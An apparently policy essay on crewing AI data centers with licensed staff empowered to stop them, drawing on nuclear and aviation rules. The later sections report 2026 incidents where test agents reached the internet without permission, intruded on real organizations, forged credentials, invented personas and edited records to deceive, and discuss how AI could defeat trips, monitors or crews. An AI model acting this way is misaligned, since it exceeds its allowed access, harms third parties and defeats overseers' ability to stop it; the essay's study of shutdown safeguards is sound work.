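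A fixed number also goes out of date. The NRC acknowledges that its table could require too many or too few operators for new kinds of reactor. Under one set of rules, it now lets developers propose their own crew sizes with a supporting analysis.

Workload analysis protects against a crew that is present but can't keep up. Its results depend heavily on who chooses the tests. A manufacturer has an incentive to choose mild scenarios, and its test pilots know they are being watched, unlike a tired crew on the last flight of the week. Regulators can reduce the problem by choosing which failures to test and using ordinary crews.

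A bigger difficulty for an AI site is that staff whose main duty is to carry out a stop order have almost nothing to do on a normal night. Even an honest workload analysis could therefore find that an automated data hall needs no one. The NRC's contractors foresaw a similar effect at reactors, where automatic systems that bring the plant to a safe state without human action could reduce the crew. A regulator using this method for AI should therefore make the company analyze the work of a shutdown, with the remote software unavailable and the night crew on duty, rather than normal operation.

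Managerial targets are useful against shortages that develop slowly, because training takes years. The National Academies estimated that a new controller at a center that handles high-altitude traffic would take at least 4.8 years on average to get from a job offer to full certification. But an agency can meet a target by changing its assumptions or whom it counts. The FAA is adopting a measure that counts trainees as fractions of a certified controller. This is reasonable because trainees do some of the work, but it will also make the shortage look smaller.

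Missing a staffing target has no automatic consequence. An airliner can't depart without a second pilot, but a control tower staffed below its target usually opens anyway. If lawmakers want a data center to stop operating when its crew is missing, they need to set a legal minimum. A target could still help the regulator see whether the company was training enough people to meet that minimum in three years.

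### How many employees fill one post

The estimate that one round-the-clock post takes about five employees rests on simple arithmetic. A week has 168 hours, so employees who were on shift for 40 hours every week of the year could fill a post with 4.2 people. Real employees take vacations, get sick and go to training. Suppose those absences come to about nine weeks a year. The employee is then available for 1,716 of 2,080 paid hours, or 33 hours a week on average, and the calculation becomes:

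*employees = posts × 168 ÷ 33 ≈ posts × 5.1*

Figures from the nuclear and aviation industries are close to this. NRC guidance calls for enough licensed staff to cover five shift rotations, so a site with one running reactor and four licensed people on shift needs at least 20. In the FAA model, a controller works 208 shifts a year that include some time directing traffic. At eight hours a shift, that averages 32 hours a week, so staffing one post around the clock takes just under 5.3 controllers.

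Five employees are slightly too few. Together they cover 165 of the 168 hours in a week, so someone has to work three hours of overtime even when nothing goes wrong. If one resigns, the other four cover 132 hours, and each must work another nine hours a week until a replacement is ready. A half-hour overlap for handovers at each of three daily shift changes raises the requirement from 5.1 to 5.4 employees. A law that sets a minimum crew without requiring a reserve would make overtime routine and could leave good technicians too overworked to be reliable, as in Van Loo's example.

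The calculation also assumes that one person can fill the post for a whole shift. Controllers averaged about four hours directing traffic per eight-hour shift in 2025. At that rate, staffing one position around the clock would take between ten and eleven controllers. The FAA blames poor scheduling for much of the lost time and wants more than five hours per shift, which would cut the number to about eight. Someone waiting for a stop order can do other work nearby, so five or six employees per post is a fair estimate for a data center. A job watching a screen without a break would need more.

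### What to count at an AI site

A site's power in megawatts is a poor guide to how many people it needs, although regulators can measure power easily and larger sites presumably carry larger risks. Devanney's *Manning Madness*, which argues against heavy staffing at nuclear plants, gives three people per shift for an 800-megawatt gas plant and 14 for a 450-megawatt coal plant. The coal plant had about eight times as many people per megawatt.

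At one post per 100 megawatts, rounded up, the Microsoft site in Wisconsin would need four posts at its current computing load of 369 megawatts and 23 at the load Epoch AI projects for mid-2028. The number of employees needed to fill them would rise from about 20 to about 117, even if one switch could turn off everything. A company could also cut its required crew by buying chips that did the same computing with less power. Megawatts would be more useful for deciding which sites the law covers.

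Counting per building fits the physical task better, because somebody may have to walk to the switchgear. Two posts in each of the eight buildings at Abilene would mean 16 posts and about 82 employees, well above the 57 jobs the developers promised the city. But the number would depend on what counts as a building, and a company could connect two halls with a corridor and claim they were one building.

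Copying the reactor table and counting people per control room would be the worst choice. According to the NRC's contractors, the table assumes that the controls are in permanent rooms on site and that no room serves more than two reactors. Data centers meet neither condition. Companies already monitor many of them from one distant room, and a rule that counted people per control room would put the required staff there, too far away to reach a breaker.

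Counting by function begins with the tasks needed to carry out a stop order and the time allowed for them. Suppose, using invented figures, that a site has eight halls, one person needs six minutes to reach and shut down each hall, and the law allows fifteen minutes. Each person can shut down two halls in time, so the site needs four people to shut down all eight. If a fifth person receives and checks the order and a sixth is a spare, the site has six posts and about 31 employees.

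This method gives companies a reason to make their sites easier to shut down. If the company in the example installed a panel that opened the breakers in every hall, one person could do the switching. That would be an improvement as long as the panel worked. But the panel could fail, or an intruder or a hostile AI system might disable it, and the smaller crew would then miss the deadline. The company should have to either show that the smaller crew can meet the deadline by hand with the panel out of service or keep the larger crew.

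The best rule would probably set the number of people by the functions they must perform and add a fixed minimum, much as the FAA combines its cockpit test with the two-pilot rule. The minimum should be at least two people at each site, since one person can faint, refuse or be the insider. The law should also define a site by how long it takes to walk across it, so that two people could not count as the crew for halls a mile apart.

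## Licensing operators and giving them authority to stop

Even a fully staffed crew needs people who know how to shut the site down and will do so without first calling a manager for permission. The NRC examines every reactor operator individually to check competence. Its rules also set written shutdown limits and include a clause on who may break the rules in an emergency, which give operators the authority to act.

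### How a reactor operator earns a license

Under eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses*, before a person can be licensed as a reactor operator, the company that runs the plant must ask the NRC to test the applicant, certify that the applicant has finished its training program, and show that it needs another operator. Training commonly takes a year and a half to two years. The trainee must make at least five significant changes to the reactor's power or nuclear reaction during that time, either at the real controls or on a simulator that reproduces that plant's control room. A physician must also find the applicant fit and repeat the examination every two years.

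The written exam for operators has 75 questions and a pass mark of 80%, according to the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*. Senior operators answer another 25 questions on directing the plant, and need 80% overall and 70% on the extra questions. The questions sample subjects from reactor physics to emergency procedures. In the operating test, applicants walk through the plant with an examiner and then handle alarms and accidents, usually on the simulator. Examiners also judge whether applicants can work in a control room team.

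The NRC's *Operator Licensing Examination Performance Trends* counts 6,769 passes and 449 failures on first attempts from 2007 to 2022, a pass rate of about 94%. Of the failures, 345 were on the written exam and 104 on the operating test. These figures are a poor measure of how hard the exam is, because companies seldom put forward a trainee they expect to fail. An applicant must wait two months to reapply after a first failure, six months after a second, and two years after each later one.

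Companies write most of the exams themselves, including 389 of the 424 written exams from fiscal 2013 to 2022. This gives them an incentive to write easy questions, though the NRC had to approve each of those exams. The agency's inspector general audited the arrangement and judged the oversight effective, but found gaps in the guidance that examiners follow (NRC OIG, 2024).

A license covers one facility and lasts at most six years. To keep it active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in a licensed position every calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning to duty. Operators must also repeat a retraining program that lasts up to two years, with a written exam in each cycle and an operating test every year.

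In September 2026, the NRC proposed more flexibility in licensing control room staff as part of a broad regulatory overhaul (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*).

A U.S. airline pilot must normally fly 1,500 hours and pass a written test and a flight test to earn the basic airline certificate, then earn a separate rating for each type of large aircraft. Captains return to the simulator about every six months. Air traffic controllers spend a few months at the FAA's academy and then qualify position by position at a single facility. A controller who moves to another tower has to qualify again.

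### What a license adds to a company certificate

A data center company could give its technicians the same training and issue its own certificates, but a license from a regulator adds a legal duty that the employer can't waive. Part 55 binds operators personally to follow the NRC's rules and orders, so an operator whose manager asks for something illegal can answer that both of them would be breaking the law.

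Licensed operators also face personal penalties. The NRC can suspend or revoke a license for a false statement in the application, a willful violation or any conduct it considers a hazard to safe operation, and it can seek fines. Willful violations can be crimes. A technician with only a company certificate risks being fired, but the company might instead reward the technician for ignoring a stop order and keeping the servers running.

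A reactor operator's license gives its holder less independence than a pilot's certificate does. The license expires when the holder leaves the company, or when the company decides that the holder no longer needs it. An operator who angers management by shutting down a plant could therefore lose both job and license. A pilot's certificate remains valid after a dismissal, so the pilot can join another airline without earning a new one.

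An AI staffing law should copy the licensing arrangement for pilots. The regulator would issue each operator a personal license covering general knowledge, and a separate endorsement for each site would show that the operator knows its layout, such as where the breakers are. A dismissed operator would lose only the endorsement. This would help operators most if they live near several data centers, since a license does little to protect someone with only one possible employer.

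Individual licensing can also shift blame from executives to technicians. An executive who cuts the training budget or discourages stops may hold no license, while a technician who hesitates could lose theirs. The law would have to punish a company more heavily for obstructing a stop than it punishes a technician for stopping too slowly. It should also protect technicians who act in good faith on an order that turns out to be mistaken, or sensible people won't take the job.

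### The authority to shut down

A licensed operator at the controls of a U.S. reactor may trip it by hand without asking anyone. Plant procedures require this if the automatic system should have tripped the reactor and didn't. As a condition of every plant's license, the NRC allows only licensed operators to work the controls, apart from supervised trainees and a few similar exceptions. Unlicensed managers who want the reactor back at full power therefore have to persuade an operator to do it.

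Operators can rely on the plant's technical specifications as well as their own judgment. These list the equipment that must work, the limits the plant must stay within, and the time allowed to fix a problem. At a typical pressurized-water reactor, if a limit is broken and the specifications give no other remedy, the crew has one hour to begin preparing for shutdown and must have the reactor shut down within seven hours. The deadline helps operators as much as it constrains them, because they can point to it when a manager asks for another day.

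Until 1983, a nuclear plant could not depart from its license conditions or technical specifications even in an emergency that made compliance dangerous, as the NRC acknowledged when it proposed a new clause in 1982. The clause, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant take reasonable action that departs from these requirements when the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and no permitted action that would protect people equally well is immediately apparent. Under 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator must approve the departure. The NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* explains that this is the lowest rank that may approve it, so someone with more authority may also do so. The newer rules for advanced reactors keep the clause and let a new category of operator, the generally licensed reactor operator, approve departures too,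 according to the eCFR.

A pilot's authority is broader. The eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot in command "the final authority as to" the operation of the aircraft. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires, without a senior colleague's approval. A pilot who departs from a controller's clearance must tell air traffic control as soon as possible and get a new one, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015). At an airline, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground share responsibility for releasing a flight, so either can keep it from leaving.

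The same asymmetry would suit a data center. One licensed person should be able to stop a hall, but restarting it should require two, one of them from outside the company. Otherwise, a single manager could restart the servers ten minutes later, and the stop would achieve little.

A legislature would need to change the reactor clause before applying it to AI. A reactor crew might use 50.54(x) to keep equipment on when the rules require switching it off, which makes sense when stopping can be dangerous. In a data center, a clause that also let staff keep equipment running would allow the company, or an AI system talking to the crew, to argue that the servers are doing something vital and that public safety therefore requires ignoring a stop order. The AI version should let staff break contracts, security procedures and company rules to carry out a stop. It should let them delay a stop only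 when somebody at the site is in physical danger, such as an electrician working inside the switchgear, and should require them to report the delay at once, as a pilot would.

### Whether people use the authority

Operators manually start many of the unplanned trips at U.S. reactors each year, so they do use their authority to stop. But trip records omit cases where a crew should have tripped the reactor and instead kept it running. Some of these cases have been discovered in other ways.

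Operators at two American nuclear plants held licenses and had the authority to stop, but kept going when problems arose. In April 1994, marsh grass clogged the cooling-water intake at the Salem plant in New Jersey. The crew could have shut the reactor down, but they cut power quickly to try to keep it running. The reactor cooled too much, the operators raised power to compensate, and the automatic system shut it down. At the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, operators continued a startup in November 2015 under pressure from managers outside the control room and had trouble controlling the water level in the reactor's cooling system. In 2016 the NRC warned the owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, that operators there did not feel free to raise safety concerns. In 2020 the NRC proposed a fine of about $900,000 over the startup and the inaccurate account it had received of it.

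Pilots also hesitate to stop. Airlines tell them to abandon a landing if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up close to the runway, but the Flight Safety Foundation found that crews do so in only about 3% of such approaches. Crews continue the rest, probably because most end safely. Similarly, a technician who has received ten stop orders and seen no harm from the AI system each time might well begin to treat later orders as optional.

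People sometimes defy their employer even when doing so ruins its expensive equipment. During the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, an executive at the plant's owner told the site superintendent, Masao Yoshida, to stop pumping seawater into a reactor because the prime minister's office had not yet approved it. Seawater ruins a reactor, but Yoshida judged that cooling it mattered more. He quietly told his staff to carry on, then announced over a video link that the pumping would stop. This gives some reason to hope that a crew will act on its own judgment, but it also shows how easily people on site can fake obedience. The authority that issues a stop order should independently check that the site has complied, for instance by asking the utility whether the site's power draw has fallen.

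Commercial pressure could be heavier at a data center than at a reactor. At an assumed $2 an hour per H100-equivalent processor, the Wisconsin site described earlier, with the equivalent of 446,000 of them, would lose about $890,000 for every hour it was stopped. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at an assumed $50 per megawatt-hour would lose $50,000 an hour. The technician would also see the loss immediately but might never see the harm that the stop prevented.

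American nuclear employers may not punish workers for raising safety concerns, or for refusing to break the law if they have told the employer what is illegal. Workers have 180 days to file a complaint with the Department of Labor. A similar law covers airline workers. These laws mostly help after the employee has lost the job, and the case can take years. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees of AI developers who report serious risks, but it would probably not cover an electrician who works for the data center's landlord. A staffing law could protect workers better by presuming that any dismissal within, say, a year of the worker ordering a stop was retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise.

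### Four ways to stop a data center

"Stop" can mean several things at a data center, and each needs different people. The table lists four kinds in order of severity. The times are rough estimates for a large site with a trained crew.

| Stop | Who can do it | How fast | What it damages | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End the job | Engineers at the AI company or the cloud provider, usually off-site | Seconds to minutes | Work since the last saved copy | Software that restarts failed jobs; an AI system with control of that software; copies at other sites |
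| Cut the network links | Network engineers remotely, or technicians where the cables enter | Minutes | Service to every customer on those links | A forgotten backup link; copies at other sites |
| Power down a hall | Electricians and facilities engineers on site | Minutes to tens of minutes | Unsaved work, and some hardware that will not restart | A second power feed; batteries in the racks; breakers that someone can close remotely; jobs that move to other halls |
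| Cut site power | Electricians on site, with help from the utility | Ten minutes to an hour | All of the above, plus cooling and building systems | Batteries, generators or an on-site power plant; copies at other sites |

Ending the job does the least damage, but facility staff usually can't do it because they have no account on the system that schedules the computing. Ending it also depends on software that may be part of the problem. Operators of large training runs want interrupted work to resume automatically, and the tools that kept Meta's Llama 3 run going through hundreds of faults could also restart a job that someone had stopped on purpose.

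Cutting the network isolates the AI system but leaves it running. This is the most useful stop if the danger is that a model will attack other computers or copy itself elsewhere. Large sites usually have at least two cable routes, and often a separate connection for emergency maintenance, so the crew needs an accurate list of all of them. Cutting every link also locks out remote engineers, so only people in the building can act after that. The stop order therefore has to arrive over a channel that doesn't share those cables.

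Speed is the main difficulty. A two-terabyte model could leave the building over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 160 seconds, before a technician had found the right key. If the site capped outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the model at one gigabit per second, the same transfer would take nearly four and a half hours. The cap would improve the crew's chances of stopping the transfer more than hiring extra people would, though it might be awkward for a site that sends a lot of data to customers.

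Servers in a well-built data center hall draw power from two separate feeds, so that either can fail without harm. To power down the hall, the crew has to open the breakers on both. Some racks also have their own batteries, which last a few minutes. The crew then has to make sure the breakers stay open, since many modern breakers can be closed by remote command.

Electricians already have a good way to keep dangerous equipment switched off. Before working on it, they turn it off and put a personal padlock on the breaker. U.S. workplace safety rules generally allow only the person who attached the lock to remove it. The padlock prevents a colleague from turning the power back on by mistake and electrocuting them, and it would also prevent a remote operator or a hostile AI system from restoring power. A staffing law could require breakers that accept such a lock and require that an outside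 official hold the second key.

To cut power to the whole site, the crew has to prevent the generators from starting, disconnect the utility supply, and disconnect the batteries or wait for them to run down. The building may lose its cooling, lights and electronic doors, so the emergency lighting, fire alarms and exits need their own power supply. A sudden loss of hundreds of megawatts of demand can also disturb the grid, so the crew should warn the grid operator first if there is time.

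If a company runs the same model in five places, the authority would have to send five stop orders at once, and the model would keep running until the slowest crew had carried out its order.

### Automatic trips

An obvious objection is that a machine can trigger a shutdown faster than a person can. Reactor protection systems detect a dangerous reading and begin dropping the control rods within a second or two. Designers generally assume that operators will do nothing useful in the first minutes of an accident. If a model can copy itself in under three minutes, an automatic cutoff seems to be the only stop quick enough.

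The objection is right about very fast dangers, and a data center should have automatic trips for them. One kind would cut the network connection when outgoing traffic exceeded a limit. Another would shut down a hall unless a signed message from an outside authority arrived every few minutes, so that blocking the message would stop the servers. But people would still have to choose the limits, maintain the equipment and notice when it hasn't worked.

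The Salem plant had an earlier example of this, eleven years before the marsh grass incident. On February 25, 1983, its automatic system detected low water in a steam generator and sent a trip signal, but both breakers that should have released the control rods stuck, largely because of poor maintenance. The operators tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then discovered that the automatic trip had also failed three days earlier. Nobody had noticed because an operator had happened to trip the reactor by hand at almost the same moment.

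Automatic trips can also be targets. In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia planted malicious software, later named Triton, in the controllers that would shut the plant down in an emergency. The controllers had a physical key switch to block reprogramming, but someone had left it in the position that allowed changes. The intruders gave themselves away when they made a mistake that caused the controllers to shut the plant down. An AI system trying to keep running would also have a reason to attack the trip, and could do it more patiently. The trip should therefore run on simple hardware that can't be reprogrammed over the network.

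Operators can also undermine an automatic safety system that is working. At Three Mile Island, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds and the emergency cooling pumps started. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the flow, and much of the core melted. An AI staffing law should let staff order a shutdown, but not cancel an automatic one until someone outside the company has looked at the cause.

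It is harder to make companies trust a trip by law. If a trip shuts down a data hall twice a month for no reason, the company will lose a lot of money and want to raise the limit or bypass it. Reactor companies need the NRC's approval to change the trip settings in their technical specifications. A data center company should need similar approval, and the licensed staff should check the actual settings against the approved ones on every shift.

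### An exam for data center operators

Nobody yet has a syllabus for this job, but the NRC has a procedure for new kinds of reactor that lack one. According to the NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing*, the company first analyzes every task that operators perform in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. It then lists the knowledge and abilities those tasks require, and experienced people rate how important each item is to safety. The exam tests a representative sample of the list. The exam therefore depends on the task analysis, and if a data center company left out "open both feeds to hall 3 with the control software down", the exam would never test it.

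A written exam for data center operators could cover the following:

- how power reaches the racks from the grid, generators and batteries, and which breakers isolate each hall
- every network connection, including the maintenance links
- how to recognize a genuine stop order, and what to do if the channel for it fails
- which equipment must stay on to protect people in the building
- the operator's legal duties and protections, and who may approve a restart

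The practical test should take place on site, partly because few data centers have anything like a reactor simulator. An examiner could hand the applicant an order during a night shift and time the walk to the switchgear. Where live switching would be too disruptive, the applicant could point to each breaker and describe the action, then perform it in a hall that is out of service. The examiner should add complications, such as a breaker that won't open, a forged order, or a phone call from someone claiming to be the chief executive who says to wait. The call may be the most revealing part because it tests whether the applicant will use the authority to stop.

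An overall pass mark of 80% would be a mistake because someone could reach it while getting every question about forged orders wrong. The NRC's separate 70% mark for senior operators partly addresses this, but a short list of tasks that every applicant must perform correctly would be better. The medical check could simply require the operator to be able to cover the distance and work the switchgear in heavy protective clothing.

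An electrician who already works at the site might need a few weeks of extra training, far less than a reactor operator. Finding enough examiners could take longer. If 100 AI sites each needed 31 licensed employees, as in the six-post example in the previous section, the regulator would have to examine 3,100 people. The NRC has averaged about 450 first-time applicants a year since 2007. At that pace, the first round would take almost seven years. A shorter exam would speed this up, as would provisional licenses for experienced staff, provided they expired after a fixed period.

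## Deciding when an AI system should be stopped

A licensed data center technician with the authority to cut power may not know that anything is wrong. Reactor operators watch temperature, pressure, water level and the rate of the nuclear reaction, which have written limits and a physical link to the danger. Fuel that loses its cooling water, for example, overheats. Data center instruments show power, heat, coolant flow and failed parts, but these readings don't reveal what an AI model is doing.

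### What facility staff can see

Contracts and encryption keep staff from seeing most of what the instruments don't detect. In a colocation building, customers often keep their servers in locked cages, and the landlord promises not to look at their data. The building's staff usually have no accounts on those servers. A network engineer may see how much data leaves and where it goes, but usually can't read it, because the computers at each end encrypt it. Some newer processors also encrypt data in memory, so even the cloud company can't read it. A law that let every technician inspect customers' data would create a large new security risk.

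Facility staff are also far removed from the people who understand the model. An electrician at the Abilene campus might work for a contractor, while Oracle runs the computers and OpenAI uses them. An electrician who noticed something odd might not know whom to call at OpenAI, and nobody there would have to explain a training run to them. A developer can also split one run across several campuses, or serve one model from dozens of sites. Each crew then handles a fraction of the work, and might see nothing unusual even if the whole pattern would be alarming.

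On-site staff can judge a few things well. They can tell from the power draw when servers in a supposedly idle hall are working hard. They may also notice a breaker that closes without a local command, or a network cable that isn't on the drawings.

### How trained operators misread a reactor

Better instruments would not guarantee a correct decision. At Three Mile Island, licensed operators with a room full of instruments misunderstood the state of their reactor for more than two hours. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* gives the main sequence of events.

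At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The turbine and then the reactor therefore shut down automatically. Backup pumps could not help at first because closed valves blocked both of their lines. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979) lists this as one of six failures. Pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but it then stuck open and cooling water escaped as steam. The control room light that seemed to confirm the valve had closed showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

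The operators needed to know whether water covered the fuel, but no instrument measured that. The designers had seen no need for one because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators relied instead on the water level in the pressurizer, a connected tank that controls pressure. That level stayed high even as the reactor lost water, partly because steam forming elsewhere in the system pushed water into the tank.

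Emergency pumps had started automatically and were forcing water in. The operators had learned in training not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because pressure then becomes hard to control, so they cut back the emergency flow. When the main coolant pumps began to vibrate, they turned those off. The core overheated and about half of it melted. More than 100 alarms had gone off in the first few minutes, which made the useful ones hard to pick out. The leak stopped only after a supervisor who had arrived for the next shift had the crew close a second valve on the same line.

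Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back emergency cooling while a relief valve was stuck open. Their reactor was at low power, and they found the leak in about twenty minutes. An engineer at the company that made both reactors urged his employer to warn other plants, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island when the accident began.

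After the Three Mile Island accident, reactor companies rewrote their emergency procedures. Operators now respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, and restore cooling before they work out what has broken. Data center crews need procedures like these even more, because they have almost no way to work out what an AI system is doing.

### Who noticed the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute disclosed that AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through long tasks, had attacked real organizations during safety tests. The testers had given the agents hacking exercises and turned off some of the usual safeguards.

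The most serious case began inside OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The people who led the company's response in July did not learn of its significance. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about suspicious network activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced it to a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. An outage on July 4 led to a fuller investigation. The company took the affected software offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on July 7.

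Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it noticed the intrusion from a pattern in those alerts before OpenAI did. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face correctly attributed the attack to autonomous AI agents but could not identify the model behind them. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer checking whether the attack had affected its data.

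A new alarm on July 19 led OpenAI to discover what its agents had done on July 20, 12 days after they had regained internet access and 23 days after the June alarm. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had already contained the attack by the time OpenAI told it about the agents' role. OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down every use of the main model and its close relatives by July 23, but the company later found another version, which it shut down on July 29. To carry out an order to stop a particular model, a company therefore needs a complete list of where that model is running.

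The British case was discovered faster. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, ran one hacking exercise 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. This behavior began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 records of older tests for similar behavior, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

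Anthropic found its own cases only when it reviewed 141,006 past test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations, in incidents dating back as far as April. The two organizations it initially reached had not noticed, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, it found a fourth incident, from January. The runs involved 10 to 34 hours of active work each, so a crew that knew what was happening would have had plenty of time to cut the power.

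Facility staff almost certainly could not have known about any of these attacks, because the evidence was in network traffic, login records and the written record of each agent's work, not in the power or cooling readings. Some of the activity also took place in other companies' buildings. OpenAI's agents launched part of their attack from a program that a customer of another cloud provider had left exposed, so cutting the power at OpenAI's site would not have shut it down. Developers' own monitoring is better placed to catch misconduct, but it is still unreliable. Anthropic found that a model's reasoning can mislead this monitoring.

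### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that a developer's monitoring system could switch on a warning light in the data center's control room. Serious misconduct is presumably rare, so even a good detector would mostly raise false alarms. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that one shift in 10,000 includes a real case, that the detector catches 90% of real cases, and that it raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary shifts. A million shifts would then produce these results:

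| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real case | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Ordinary shift | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, are real. If *p* is the share of shifts with a real case, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then:

*share of alarms that are real = pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)*

Catching every real case would raise the share of alarms that are real to only 1.0%. Reducing false alarms helps much more, but the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 shifts to about 1 in 11,000 for half of all alarms to be real.

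A second test could check every alarm. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 45% of the alarms that passed both tests would be real, but the two tests would miss 19% of real cases. Independence is hard to achieve because, if both tests use the same record of an AI system's work, a false explanation in that record may cause both to make the same mistake.

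With three shifts a day, a site would have about 11 false alarms a year and one real case about every nine years. Most technicians would probably stop trusting the warning light long before they saw a real case.

Stopping the servers each time could still be right. At the earlier estimate of $890,000 an hour for the Wisconsin site, a one-hour stop with a 0.9% chance of being justified would pay for itself if it prevented about $100 million of damage in a real case. Eleven such stops a year would take up only about 0.1% of the site's running time. False alarms are acceptable if the first response is mild and easy to reverse, such as cutting the outside network links while someone investigates. They would be much harder to justify if every alarm meant cutting the power and damaging hardware.

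Anthropic's search for further incidents flagged far more records than a night crew could have checked. The company scanned roughly 481 million records for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, about 1.9%. Claude reviewed the flagged records and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, or one incident for every 2.3 million flagged records. Most of the flags were not mistakes, since an agent can use the internet for innocent reasons.

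### Letting staff judge for themselves

The simplest design lets licensed staff stop the servers whenever they believe the AI system is dangerous. They don't need an outside order, so an attacker has no message to forge or block, and they can act even if everyone outside the facility has been fooled. But staff who can't see what the system is doing would miss nearly every case in which it is dangerous. They might also stop the servers because of an alarming news story or a quarrel with their employer.

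The best reply is to limit their judgment to things they can observe. A law could tell them to stop a hall if any of these happened:

- a breaker closed without a command from anyone on site
- the hall kept drawing power after an attempt to shut it down
- someone had bypassed a cutoff or added a network link without a record
- the shutdown controls stopped responding

Like reactor operators today, the crew would act on the symptom without having to explain it. Judging from the published accounts, this list would have caught none of the 2026 incidents. It would be useful in a worse case, where an AI system or its human accomplice was interfering with the means of shutting the system down.

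### Obeying an authenticated order

A crew that receives a stop order only has to check that the order is genuine. Similarly, American missile crews compare the codes in a launch order with sealed codes in a locked safe, and do not decide whether the launch is wise.

An attacker who could forge shutdown orders could shut down a competitor's or a hospital's computers. The usual defense is a digital signature. The issuing authority signs the order with a secret key, and a device at the site checks the signature with a matching public key. The order should include the site, the time and a serial number so that nobody can reuse an old one. But attackers can steal keys. On July 13, OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key from one of the company's internal software services, then used it to forge administrator credentials that the service accepted. The authority should therefore keep its key on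 hardware that is not connected to any network and require two officials to approve its use.

The crew also needs a backup in case the checking device fails, such as sealed codes and a telephone line that doesn't use the site's network. If they can confirm only part of an order, they could cut the network links at once and leave the power on until they have confirmed the rest. Cutting the network by mistake would usually do less harm than ignoring a genuine order.

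A failure to order a shutdown is harder to guard against, because the crew has no order to check. The authority may not know about the danger, or may be afraid of the cost or the blame. In mid-July, Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it but not who was running them, and OpenAI, which was running them, did not know that they had carried out the attack. A minister with the shutdown power proposed in Britain would not have known which building to shut down.

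The best protection is to let more than one body order a stop, such as a regulator and the developer's security staff. Each additional body would mean another key to protect and probably a few more mistaken stops, but that seems worth accepting as long as none of them can restart a site. A law could also require companies to report such attacks within hours to an office that compares evidence from victims and developers.

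### Stopping when a signal fails

In the third design, the crew must stop the servers when a defined limit is crossed or a regular permission to continue does not arrive. The automatic trips described earlier could use the same signals, and the crew would act if a trip failed.

A limit relies on an indirect measure, as operators at Three Mile Island did when they relied on the pressurizer level. For example, heavy outgoing traffic may be an ordinary backup, and a model that sent data slowly enough would stay below the limit.

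If an AI system needs regular permission to keep running, an attacker can't keep it running by blocking the order to stop. The requirement can also protect against a failure to give that order, but only if someone has to look at the evidence before renewing the permission. If a computer renews it every five minutes, its arrival proves only that the computer and the connection are working. A regulator could combine an automatic permission every five minutes with another that a person must renew every week.

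The main drawback of requiring regular permission to keep running is unnecessary shutdowns. A site that needs permission every five minutes must receive 105,120 messages a year. If one in 10,000 failed to arrive and each failure stopped the site, it would stop about ten times a year. Waiting for three missed messages in a row would prevent most of these stops if the failures were unrelated. But a cut cable would block all three, so the messages should travel by at least two separate routes.

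A long grace period prevents nuisance shutdowns, but it gives a dangerous system more time. The response could therefore become stronger in stages, so that a broken connection would seldom destroy anyone's work. The crew might cut the network links if the system has gone 15 minutes without permission to keep running, and start powering down halls after several hours.

These designs can cover some of each other's gaps. A regulator could use stop orders as the normal method and let permissions expire if the authority stopped communicating. Staff would use their own judgment only when they saw physical signs of tampering.

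### When the AI system persuades or deceives the crew

An AI system might try to talk the crew out of stopping it. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 invented several people and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve its malicious code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer still refused. AISI found that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm, and by a narrow margin.

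A technician on a night shift could face a more convincing attempt, such as a call in a manager's voice warning that patients will die if the servers are shut off. Urgency could also help sway a tired technician. When one of OpenAI's agents hesitated over running unauthorized code at Hugging Face, another agent used this tactic by posting the word "GO" and setting a six-minute deadline.

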